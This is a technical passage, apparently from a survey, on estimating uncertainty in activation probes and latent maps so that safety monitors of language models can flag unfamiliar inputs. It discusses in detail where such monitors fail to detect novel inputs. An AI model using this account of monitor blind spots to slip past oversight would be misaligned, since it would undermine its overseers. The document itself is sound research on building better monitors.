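1. The developer chooses a prior for the probability that an input is positive, in the form of a Beta(ε, ε) distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. If ε is below 1, most of the distribution lies near 0 and 1, which suits a property that is usually either clearly present or clearly absent. If ε is 1, all probabilities are equally likely. Larger values favour probabilities near 0.5.
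2. Each labelled example updates the distribution at its own activation. A positive label changes it to Beta(ε + s, ε) and a negative label to Beta(ε, ε + s), where s is the weight of one example.
3. To extend these updates to other activations, the method writes the probability as sigmoid(f_α − f_β). Roughly, f_α is the logarithm of the evidence for a positive label and f_β the logarithm of the evidence for a negative one. Each has its own Gaussian process.
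4. The method converts every label into two noisy numerical measurements, one of f_α and one of f_β. The posterior then has an exact formula, as in linear regression, and needs no iterative training.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and s to 5. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), so one positive example raises the probability at its own activation from 0.5 to 5.1/5.2, or 0.98. If the developer then adds a negative example at the same activation, the distribution becomes Beta(5.1, 5.1), which has a mean of 0.5, just like the prior. But its standard deviation is 0.15, compared with 0.46 for the prior, which distinguishes evidence that the label is ambiguous from a lack of evidence.

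The probe reports three numbers for each input:

- The judged probability is the average of the distribution, and is comparable to an ordinary probe's score.
- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so episteme is high when the probe has pinned the probability down and low when it hasn't.
- Alea is the average entropy of the label itself. It is 0 if the label is certain given the probability, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if the label is a coin flip.

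Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with olives. When psychologists asked people whether an olive is a fruit, only about 60% said yes. The doubt there comes from the fuzzy edge of the word "fruit", and more olives wouldn't remove it. Now suppose someone sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket", a made-up word. They may be about 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket, but this time the doubt comes from having seen one example. The probe gave these results:

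| Question | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an olive a fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Is an olive on a tree a blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Episteme separates the two cases as intended. Wang and colleagues argue that a rational probe with little evidence should also keep its judged probability close to 50%, but the blicket answer is 91%. In another demonstration, the probe gave a second rabbit a probability of 96% after a single photograph of a rabbit. Adding a dog as a negative example reduced this to 60%. A monitor would therefore need to use episteme, or something like it, as a separate signal.

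### What the cosine kernel leaves out

The kernel in the paper is

k(a, a′) = v (a·a′ + 1) / (√(‖a‖ + 1) √(‖a′‖ + 1)), where v = log(1/ε + 1)

and ‖a‖ is the length of the activation. The method requires k(a, a) to equal v for every activation, so that the prior is the same everywhere. The printed formula doesn't satisfy this. For an activation of length 10, it gives 101v/11, or about 9v. The formula works if the lengths in the denominator are squared, which is presumably what Wang and colleagues intended, since they call it a cosine kernel. With squared lengths, it equals v times the cosine of the angle between the two activations after appending a 1 to each.

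This makes the Gaussian process equivalent to a Bayesian linear probe on activations rescaled to the same length. The rescaling strongly affects the uncertainty. The table compares the linear probe from the worked example with a Gaussian process probe on the same 100 activations, using squared lengths, ε = 0.1 and s = 5.

| Activation | Latent variance, linear probe | Latent variance, Gaussian process probe |
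|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| (5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| (1, 5) | 25 | 4.44 |
| (1, 50) | 2,500 | 4.79 |

The variance can never exceed its value under the prior, which is 2v, or about 4.80 here. Wang and colleagues note the same limit as a lower bound on episteme. The cap does little harm to an alarm, because the variances at (1, 5) and (1, 50) are both far above any sensible threshold.

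The loss of length matters more. In the linear probe, a small error in a weight is multiplied by the size of the activation, so the variance grows as an input moves outward. Rescaling removes this growth, and in this example every point on the first axis gets the same variance, even (500, 0). Real activations are often much longer than 1, which makes the appended 1 negligible. The kernel then gives almost the same values for two activations that point the same way, even if one is ten times as long. A monitor using this score would need another check for inputs unusual mainly in length. Rescaling could still help in a model where length varies for reasons unrelated to the property of interest.

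### Tests of Gaussian process probes

Wang and colleagues ran controlled tests on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of a single object in a room. The colours of the floor, wall and object vary, as do the object's size and shape. The team trained three small image networks on different combinations of these properties and then probed the networks' activations. The Gaussian process probe predicted labels about as well as an ordinary linear probe. Both probes needed as few as 10 examples for the colour properties. They could also read colours from a network trained only on size and shape, probably because the network had to use colour to tell the object from its background.

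The main baseline was a set of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the examples, and the disagreement among them measured uncertainty. To compare the two methods on ambiguous labels, the researchers randomly flipped positive labels to negative, so that a positive image kept its label with a known probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The Gaussian process probe's estimated probabilities correlated better with the true ones than the baseline's did at every size of reference set.

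When the true probability was 0.5 and the resampled probes had eight or more examples, they gave about half of the positive images a probability above 0.8 and the other half one below 0.2. The average was about right, but almost every individual answer was wrong. A likely reason is that a linear probe with many more weights than examples can fit even random labels perfectly, so the resampled probes all fitted the noise. They also had higher episteme with two examples than with more. The Gaussian process probe's answers centred on 0.5, and its alea rose towards the correct value of 0.69 with more examples. Its built-in assumption about how much evidence one label provides stops it from fitting every label exactly.

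For OOD detection, the researchers used the latent variance as the unfamiliarity score because it takes less computation than episteme. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour distance, the 100 resampled probes and the confidence of a single linear probe. One test used 3D Shapes, with 1,024 familiar and 1,024 unfamiliar images. The others used ten pairs of categories, such as dogs and snakes or cats and birds, from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each pair, they scored 128 new photographs from the familiar categories and 128 unfamiliar images, using activations from two pretrained image models. The Gaussian process probe consistently performed about as well as the best baseline, though it was not the best method on every task.

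However, every unfamiliar image in these tests was uniform random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph of a dog. A safety monitor has to recognise inputs such as a new kind of deception in fluent English, which shares most of its features with the reference set. The tests also used only image models. They show that the latent variance responds to extreme novelty, but provide little evidence about near-OOD text.

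Wang and colleagues noticed that their variance formula looks very similar to the Mahalanobis distance, and suggested that the distance did worse because they had fewer examples than dimensions. The derivation above supports this explanation. The prior in a Gaussian process probe acts as shrinkage, so a well-regularised Mahalanobis distance on rescaled activations might have done about as well.

### Laplace approximations for ordinary probes

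A developer who already has a trained probe can add a posterior without retraining it. The sigmoid in an ordinary probe rules out an exact formula for the posterior, but the Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian that is close to it. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains why this takes so little extra work. Many developers add a penalty on large weights during training, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. The trained weights are then the peak of the posterior, and the only extra step is to measure how sharply the training loss curves upward around that peak. The more gently it curves, the wider the range of weights that fit the data.

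For a linear probe, the posterior covariance is

Σ_post = (Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) aᵢaᵢᵀ + I/τ²)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the reference examples and pᵢ is the probe's score for example i. Examples with scores near 0 or 1 add little precision, because small changes to the weights barely affect those scores.

In a large network, researchers often apply the method to the last layer only and treat everything before it as fixed. An activation monitor fits this description exactly, with the language model as the fixed part and the probe as the last layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a simple formula to average the sigmoid over the posterior:

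softened score = sigmoid((w·a + b) / √(1 + πV/8)),

where V is the latent variance. A large V pulls the score towards 0.5 but never across it, so at a threshold of 0.5 the probe's decisions stay the same.

Suppose the 100 activations at (±1, 0) have the expected label 90% of the time. With τ² = 1, training gives w ≈ (2, 0), the probe from the first section. The approximation changes its scores as follows:

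| Activation | Original score | Latent variance | Softened score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| (5, 0) | 0.99995 | 2.2 | 0.9994 |
| (1, 50) | 0.88 | 2,500 | 0.52 |

The correction works well at (1, 50) but hardly changes the score at (5, 0). Kristiadi and colleagues proved that as an input to a two-class ReLU network grows without limit, the softened confidence stays below a bound that is less than 1, whereas Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary confidence tends to 1. But the bound can be very high. In this example, the softened confidence approaches 0.99998 as the input moves outward along the first axis, and more training data would push that limit even closer to 1.

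The experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues show the same mixture of success and failure. The table gives the results for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, with confidence averaged over all images of each kind.

| Test images | Confidence before | Confidence after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 97% | 93% | | |
| House numbers | 63% | 46% | 0.958 | 0.964 |
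| Scenes | 75% | 57% | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Random noise, multiplied by 2,000 | 99% | 17% | 0.109 | 1.000 |

The method solved the problem of extremely large inputs, which the theorem describes, but barely improved detection of real photographs. It also failed on scaled noise in a network that classified all ten handwritten digits, where confidence stayed at 99.9% and AUROC was only 0.096. The theorem covers only two classes, and the method worked on a two-digit version of the task. The researchers chose the prior variance using random noise as the example of unfamiliar input, which probably favoured the method in the noise tests.

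Daxberger and colleagues found the same pattern on unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 network, their most robust version of the approximation lowered average confidence on those images from 76% to 56%, but AUROC rose only from 0.921 to 0.924. An ensemble of separately trained networks reached 0.940. Lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs is useful to someone who reads the scores as probabilities, but it does little for detection unless the scores of familiar inputs fall by less. Both studies also used confidence as the detection score, which mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. A monitor could use the latent variance alone instead.

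### Is a posterior over the last layer enough?

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists two limitations of the last-layer approach. The approach assumes that the posterior has a single peak, and it ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. The first limitation matters little for a linear probe, because its training problem is convex and so the posterior has no separate peaks.

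The limitation concerning features is harder to assess. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared a posterior over a network's last layer with one over all its weights, using a linear approximation of the network for both. Neither version was consistently better on several image tasks, including unfamiliar photographs. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to classify film reviews, and tested whether the variance could separate its wrong answers from its right ones. The full version had an AUROC of 0.842 and the last-layer version 0.823, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took about a tenth of the time. Ensembles of whole networks did best on the image tasks where it was feasible to run them.

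Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. This is encouraging for probes, but they compared only two ways of building a posterior around the same trained network. If the language model produces much the same activation for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, no posterior over the probe's weights can distinguish them.

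Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also be hard to separate in practice. Qchohi and Rossi trained a small transformer to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in its prompt, and applied a last-layer Laplace approximation. They sampled several sets of weights from the posterior, then subtracted the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The difference is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty because it is zero when all the sampled weights give the same prediction. When they replaced some of the answers in the prompt with random ones, aleatoric uncertainty rose, as expected, but so did epistemic uncertainty. Part of the epistemic rise may be legitimate, since the model had not trained on prompts with wrong answers. Even so, a developer can't assume that a rise in epistemic uncertainty comes from a new topic or a new kind of attack,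 because a noisy prompt may be the only cause.

### Bayesian models between layers

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, used Bayesian linear regression differently. Their models use the whole activation at one layer to predict how each number in it changes by the next layer. They fitted one set of models on multiple-choice questions that a language model had answered correctly and another on questions it had answered wrongly. For a new question, they computed how probable the observed activations were under each set. A final classifier, trained on labelled right and wrong answers, combined the 100 most informative of these results into a single score.

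The table shows how well several scores separated right answers from wrong ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One score is the model's own confidence, and all the others include that confidence as an input. The last two rows give the best version of each method.

| Score | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.809 | 0.650 |
| Classifier on raw activations | 0.811 | 0.829 |
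| Bayesian models between layers | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| Non-Bayesian models between layers | 0.812 | 0.830 |

The large improvement on Qwen3-8B came from using the activations. The Bayesian models added almost nothing to a classifier on the raw activations, and versions without a posterior did just as well. This is probably because the training set had almost 100,000 questions. With that much data, the uncertainty in the weights is tiny compared with the noise term σ², so a Bayesian model and an ordinary one make nearly the same predictions.

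The study also measured whether an answer was correct, not whether the input was unfamiliar. The final classifier was an ordinary probe, tested on questions from the same dataset as its training examples, so it could be confidently wrong on a new kind of question. A developer could get an unfamiliarity score from the regressions between layers by fitting them on the whole reference set and flagging inputs whose activations they predicted badly, but Dakhmouche and colleagues did not test this.

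## Can the geometry of the latent space carry uncertainty?

A Gaussian process probe puts a probability distribution over one function, the probe's output. Gaussian processes can also model the activations themselves. A developer can fit a low-dimensional map that gives each activation in the reference set a latent position, meaning a few coordinates that are inferred rather than observed. The developer can treat the map as uncertain wherever examples are scarce. A monitor could then raise an alarm for an activation that falls in one of these uncertain areas or fits nowhere on the map.

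### The Gaussian process latent variable model

Suppose that every activation a has D numbers, but the reference set varies mainly in q ways, with q much smaller than D. A latent variable model describes each activation as

a = f(z) + noise,

where z is a map position with q coordinates and f converts positions into activations. If f is linear and the positions follow a Gaussian distribution, the activations do too, and the model amounts to a Mahalanobis distance with a simplified covariance matrix.

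The Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM) lets f curve by giving each of its D component functions a Gaussian process prior. Training then adjusts the positions and the kernel to make the reference activations as probable as possible. *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries* (Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with 200 copies of one handwritten digit, each rotated by a different angle. The images form a loop on a two-dimensional map, and the posterior over f has low variance along the loop and high variance in the empty middle.

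### Distances on an uncertain map

Tosi and colleagues measure a path on the map by how far the activation moves along it. Straight-line distance on the map is a poor measure of this, because f can stretch one region and compress another. The Jacobian J is a table with D rows and q columns that lists how fast each number in the activation changes in each map direction. A small step δ on the map changes the activation by Jδ, so the step's squared length is δᵀJᵀJδ. The matrix JᵀJ, called the metric, determines all lengths on the map.

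Because f is uncertain, J is too. In a GPLVM, the rows of J are independent Gaussians with the same covariance matrix, Cov(J). The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, and adding this up over D rows gives the expected metric:

E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + D·Cov(J).

The first term is the metric of the average map. The second grows where data is scarce. Suppose, for example, that the map has one coordinate and D is 1,000:

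| Region | Sum of squared average slopes | Variance of each slope | Expected squared length of a unit step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 3 | 0.001 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 |
| In a gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 10 |

A common choice of kernel makes the average map flat far from any data, so a gap would have almost no length without the second term. That term makes each unit of the gap five times as long as a unit near the data. On a map with more dimensions, the shortest paths, called geodesics, therefore tend to go around gaps.

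Tosi and colleagues tested this on photographs of a rubber duck, taken every five degrees as it turned. They generated 50 images along a geodesic and 50 along a straight line between the same two positions. The images from the geodesic were about as close to real photographs as the model's reconstructions of its own training data, while those from the straight line were poor except near its ends. On recordings of a person doing jumping jacks, the forearm's length changed drastically along the straight line but stayed close to its true value along the geodesic. These experiments show that geodesics stay near the data, but they don't test whether the map can flag an unfamiliar input.

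Tosi and colleagues warn that using only the average metric can mislead, but they add that the metric stays close to its average when D is much larger than q. Activations meet that condition, but the model also treats their D numbers as independent given the position, which is doubtful in a language model.

### From a map to an alarm

To score a new activation, a monitor first has to place it on the map. Mallasto, Hauberg and Feragen (2019), in *Probabilistic Riemannian submanifold learning with wrapped Gaussian process latent variable models*, choose the position at which the model makes the new point most probable. If the model predicts m(z) at position z, with variance v(z) for each number, the negative log density is, up to a constant,

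‖a − m(z)‖² / (2v(z)) + (D/2)·log v(z).

The smallest value over all positions could serve as the unfamiliarity score. The first term is large if the activation is far from the map's prediction. A monitor could shrink that term by choosing a position in a gap, where v(z) is large, but this would raise the second term.

This score could flag an input halfway between two clusters as unfamiliar, whereas a single Gaussian would rate it as perfectly familiar. A Gaussian mixture can also flag such an input, and it is much simpler. The map may work better when the reference activations lie along a curved surface, which a mixture would need many components to fit.

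The costs are substantial:

- **Fitting.** As Mallasto and colleagues note, training time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Going from 1,000 examples to 85,000, about the number of conversations that Feng and colleagues used, would multiply it by roughly 600,000. Approximations reduce this, at some loss of accuracy.
- **Placing new inputs.** An ordinary probe needs one product per input, while the map needs a search. If the search stops at a poor position, a familiar input gets a high score. Some popular mapping methods are even less suitable. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, point out that t-SNE and UMAP, which researchers often use to plot activations, can't place a new point without running the whole optimisation again.
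- **Dimension.** Most of these experiments used two-dimensional maps, partly so that people could look at them. Chen and colleagues needed 72 directions to capture 90% of the variance in the sparse features of their safe set. A grid search for geodesics becomes impractical beyond three dimensions.

Neural networks can reduce some of this computation. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network maps each input to a position in the latent space in one step, and a decoder network converts positions back into data. An ordinary decoder's uncertainty doesn't rise in the gaps between data. In *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) therefore trained several decoders with one encoder and used the decoders' disagreement as the uncertainty. On images of handwritten digits, disagreement generally grew with distance from the data, but the geodesics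 followed the data less closely than the researchers had hoped. The researchers suspected that the decoders agreed too much because all of them had trained on the same examples, so they changed the distance formula to give disagreement more weight.

### How accurate was the map's uncertainty?

Mallasto and colleagues checked a GPLVM's uncertainty directly. They compared the ordinary model with two versions that respect known constraints on the data, such as a direction always having length one. One version moves the ordinary model's predictions onto the surface that the constraints allow, and the other, the wrapped model, only makes predictions on that surface. The four datasets described the direction of a walking person's thigh bone, the outlines of single-celled algae, the diffusion of water in a brain scan, and how the prices of ten cryptocurrencies moved together.

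The researchers placed each held-out example on the map, drew 50 samples from the model's prediction there, and counted how many samples lay closer to the average prediction than the real example did. If the uncertainty were right, every count would be about equally likely. None of the three models passed this test on any of the four datasets. The wrapped model came closest on three datasets and was nearly tied on the fourth. The ordinary model's uncertainty was visibly larger.

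Part of the error may come from the test, which assigned each example to the position that fitted it best. Even with a perfect model, this tends to leave an example closer to the prediction than a random sample would be. The result also matters less for an alarm than for a probability estimate, because if the uncertainty were too large by the same factor everywhere, a threshold set on held-out data would correct for it. But all the held-out examples were familiar, so the test doesn't show whether the model would rank unfamiliar inputs correctly.

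### Feature collapse

A map of activations can only show differences that survive in the activations. Suppose that a layer receives (1, 0) or (1, 50) and passes on only the first number. Both inputs become 1, and no probe, map or distance score applied afterwards can distinguish them. Researchers call this feature collapse. It can happen because training rewards a network for separating its known classes, and keeping other differences doesn't help with that. (A later section covers the evidence on which distinctions trained networks discard.)

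From about 2020, researchers tried to prevent collapse by changing how they trained the network. The main tool was spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the method rescales the weights during training to keep that factor below a limit. It works together with residual connections, through which a layer adds its result g(x) to its input x instead of replacing it. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, and h(x) = x + g(x), then

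(1 − c)·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)·‖x − x′‖.

Two different inputs can't produce the same output, but the distance between them can still shrink at every layer. With c = 0.5, each layer can halve that distance, so ten layers could shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size.

Three methods put a distance-aware output on top of a network:

- Deep kernel learning applies a Gaussian process to the network's features and in its basic form doesn't restrict the network.
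- The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) adds spectral normalisation and approximates the Gaussian process with a Bayesian linear layer on random functions of the features.
- Deep deterministic uncertainty also uses spectral normalisation but fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis method does.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods, matching an ensemble of networks with a fraction of the computation. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the targets themselves, so they could compute the true epistemic uncertainty. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty was 0.65 for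 SNGP, among the best of 17 methods, and 0.38 for deep kernel learning.

These two methods also have different output layers, so the researchers added spectral normalisation to eight other methods. The correlation rose by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, but didn't change for ensembles and similar methods.

The same study also shows that this may help little with subtle novelty. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wines and treated red wines as unfamiliar. They then repeated the test on red and white wines that were equally far from the training data by Mahalanobis distance.

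| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On the full set, SNGP did no better than the plain distance. After matching, it performed close to chance, although the classifier's score shows the measurements still distinguished the colours well. A method that preserves distances detects inputs that are far from the training data, but these red wines differed in their combinations of features.

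Other evidence suggests that spectral normalisation isn't always necessary. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that it had almost no effect for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.945 without it and 0.941 with it. But the limit c was 3 in this test, so the guarantee above, which requires c to be below 1, didn't apply.

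For a language model, spectral normalisation would mean changing how the whole model is trained just to support the monitor, which few developers would accept. It is also unclear which distances between texts the network should preserve, since adding the single word "not" to a request reverses its meaning. Newer work therefore avoids retraining the network. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple nonlinear functions inside a network with Gaussian processes whose means equal the original functions. This provides uncertainty estimates without changing the network's predictions, but it can't restore a difference between inputs that an earlier layer has already removed.

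### Uncertainty inside language models

Language models also develop an internal geometry related to uncertainty without being designed to. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) studied value vectors, the content that attention passes from one token to another. They found the direction in which the last layer's value vectors vary most, then compared each prompt's position along it with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when many tokens are plausible. On 75 mixed prompts, the absolute rank correlation was 0.32 for Pythia-410M, 0.34 for Phi-2 and 0.59 for Llama-3.2-1B.

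In a more controlled test, the prompts contained up to eight labelled examples, and the researchers calculated how uncertain an ideal Bayesian reasoner would be after seeing them. The correlation with this ideal uncertainty was about 0.65 to 0.80 in four models, but only 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information its attention uses. In Pythia-410M, removing the direction at five layers changed the accuracy of the model's uncertainty by less than 1%. The direction therefore reflects the model's uncertainty but doesn't seem to produce it.

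In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire found curved surfaces in a model's activations instead of a single direction. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell curve, and the activations moved along smooth curves as the mean or spread of the numbers changed. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new mean, but they also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

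Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish two neighbouring means, but because of the curvature, it became less accurate as they applied it to means farther along the curve. A safety probe fitted on one part of a curved surface might fail elsewhere on it for the same reason.

The uncertainty in both studies is about what comes next in the text, or about the process that generated it. Agarwal and colleagues state that they don't mean a posterior over the model's weights. Unfamiliarity depends on the monitor's reference set. If that set contains only English, "My favourite food is" is familiar but has many plausible next words. A well-known Swahili proverb with its last word missing is unfamiliar, yet the model may predict the word with near certainty. An alarm based on next-token entropy would flag the English prompt and miss the proverb. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from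 Language Model Trajectories* is open to the same objection because it estimates the uncertainty of the model's own output, using eleven geometric features of how an activation changes from layer to layer.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, report results closer to what a monitor needs. They trained small transformers on sequences from a few common tasks and many rare ones, such as predicting the rolls of differently biased dice. For familiar tasks, the activations were mixtures of one vector per task, and the proportions closely tracked the Bayesian probability of each task. For new tasks, the activations lay along directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors. Removing the familiar-task directions eliminated all the improvement that context gave to predictions for familiar dice, but only 12% of it for new dice.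 Removing the new-task directions eliminated 96% of the improvement for new dice and 4% for familiar ones.

A monitor could measure how much of an activation lies outside the directions that the reference tasks span. But activations for new tasks separated from those directions only in transformers trained on many different tasks. When training had little variety, the activations stayed largely within those directions, so a monitor would have missed the new tasks in the models least able to handle them.

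Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were simple word tasks, such as translating into French or giving an antonym, and the new ones changed the question or the answer in an unnatural way. Activations for the new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the familiar directions in every model except Gemma-3-4B. This is weaker evidence than the dice experiments because the researchers didn't intervene on these models, and because unrelated sets of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular by chance.

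### No test as a safety monitor

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of an uncertain latent map as a safety monitor on language-model activations. The closest work is by Raval and colleagues, who trained ensembles of variational autoencoders on activations related to concepts such as power-seeking, and used a metric that lengthens distances where the decoders disagree. Many geodesics were much longer than the corresponding straight lines. They took this as evidence that the activations lie on a curved surface, though scarce data could explain some of the extra length. They used the result to motivate a method for steering the model's behaviour, but didn't test whether the metric could flag unfamiliar inputs.

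Some related methods learn a description of normal activations without an uncertain map. One of them, Deep SVDD, performed at chance level in the tests by Chen and colleagues. This may be another case of collapse, because a network can bring safe activations close to one point by sending all activations there. More encouragingly, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that as inputs became more unusual, a sparse autoencoder reconstructed their activations less accurately and activated more spurious features. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on activations. It suggests that a high loss could flag unusual activations, but leaves this to future work.

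Modeling the reference activations more accurately does not necessarily improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to an image classifier's features and gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike. As they did so, the fit to new images of familiar kinds steadily worsened, but the detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved.

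## Does disagreement among several monitors reveal unfamiliar inputs?

An ensemble is a set of monitors trained for the same task with some variation, such as different random starting weights or different samples of the reference set. The members should agree on inputs where the reference set determines the right score. On other inputs, their scores depend on random details of training, so their disagreement can serve as an unfamiliarity score. This is similar to using a posterior over weights, but it needs no formula and works for any kind of monitor. However, members can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and probes are especially prone to this.

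### Combining the members' scores

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. Another common one, mutual information, comes from splitting entropy into two parts. For a score p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 if p is 0.5 and 0 if p is 0 or 1. For an ensemble,

entropy of the mean score = mean entropy of the members' scores + mutual information.

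The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy is the average uncertainty in the members' individual predictions, which researchers usually treat as aleatoric. They treat the mutual information, which Qchohi and Rossi used, as epistemic.

| Scores of two members | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
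| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as two scores of 0.5, so the mean can't distinguish disagreement between monitors from shared uncertainty, but mutual information can. However, if two monitors both give a score of 0.9, the mutual information is 0 whether they were trained on many similar examples or are making the same mistake.

In the two-dimensional example, the ensemble detects one unfamiliar activation and misses another. Probes with second weights of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give the activation (1, 50) scores of 0.999, 0.88 and 0.05, which have a mutual information of 0.67 bits. The activation (5, 0) is also far from the data, but all three probes give it 0.99995, so the ensemble does not flag it.

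Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that small ensembles limit how high the mutual information can go. Suppose five members have a mean score of 0.02. Their mutual information is highest when four score 0 and the fifth scores 0.1, but it is still only 0.05 of the 0.14 bits of total entropy. With 50 members, one could score 1 and the rest 0, and all 0.14 bits would be mutual information. The limit applies when scores are near 0, as they are for most of a monitor's traffic, which is harmless.

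A developer can also use the highest score in the ensemble instead of measuring disagreement. At (1, 50), the highest score is 0.999, so the monitor would flag the input even though one member classifies it as safe. This rule suits a monitor for which a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, but each extra member can add false alarms. The rule also doesn't help if every member gives the input a low score.

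### Why probes often agree when they should not

Developers often train linear probes with a penalty on large weights. The training loss then has exactly one minimum, so training from ten random starting points produces the same probe each time, apart from small numerical errors. The ten probes therefore show almost no disagreement on any input, including unfamiliar ones.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proved a more general version of this result. In its test problem, a hidden coin flip determines whether the probability of a positive label is 0.9 or 0.1, and the available data contain no information about the flip. Half the members of an ideal ensemble would answer 0.9 and the other half 0.1, giving the 0.53 bits in the table above. But a network minimises its average loss by answering 0.5. Young's eight small networks converged on that answer during training,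 and their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005, even though the real uncertainty hadn't changed.

Dropping the weight penalty brings some disagreement back. If a linear model has more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the one that training finds depends on where it started. For linear regression on noiseless data, Young gives the variance of the members' outputs at an activation a as

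α²‖Pa‖²,

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Pa is the part of a that lies outside the directions spanned by the training examples. This is a reasonable unfamiliarity score for ranking inputs, since it rises as an activation moves into directions that the reference set doesn't cover. Its size is arbitrary, though, because doubling α quadruples the variance everywhere. A Bayesian linear model has the same formula with its prior variance τ² in place of α². For linear probes, then, an ensemble of this kind is at best an expensive way to approximate a posterior that a developer can compute directly.

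Bootstrapping, which Wang and colleagues used for their baseline of 100 probes, trains each member on a random resample of the reference set. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, but with a large reference set the members still learn nearly the same weights. Resampling also can't add variation that the reference set lacks. In the two-dimensional example, the second number is always near zero. If it were exactly zero, it would be zero in every resample, and every penalised probe would give it a weight of zero. All the members would then agree on a score of 0.88 for (1, 50).

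The members of an ensemble all take the same activations as input, so feature collapse affects all of them, even if their weights are very different. Members trained on the same labels will also learn the same labelling mistakes. Larger monitors can share errors too. For example, an ensemble of five guard models failed in one of the direct tests in the next section.

### Does disagreement disappear in large models?

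Ensembles of large networks tend to disagree less than ensembles of small ones. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. He divided 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups got larger, their averaged predictions disagreed less, because averages over many networks approach the same value. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images of house numbers from this disagreement slowly declined.

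Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may do something similar internally by averaging over its many units. As evidence, he extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network and recovered much of the disagreement seen in a real ensemble. He acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

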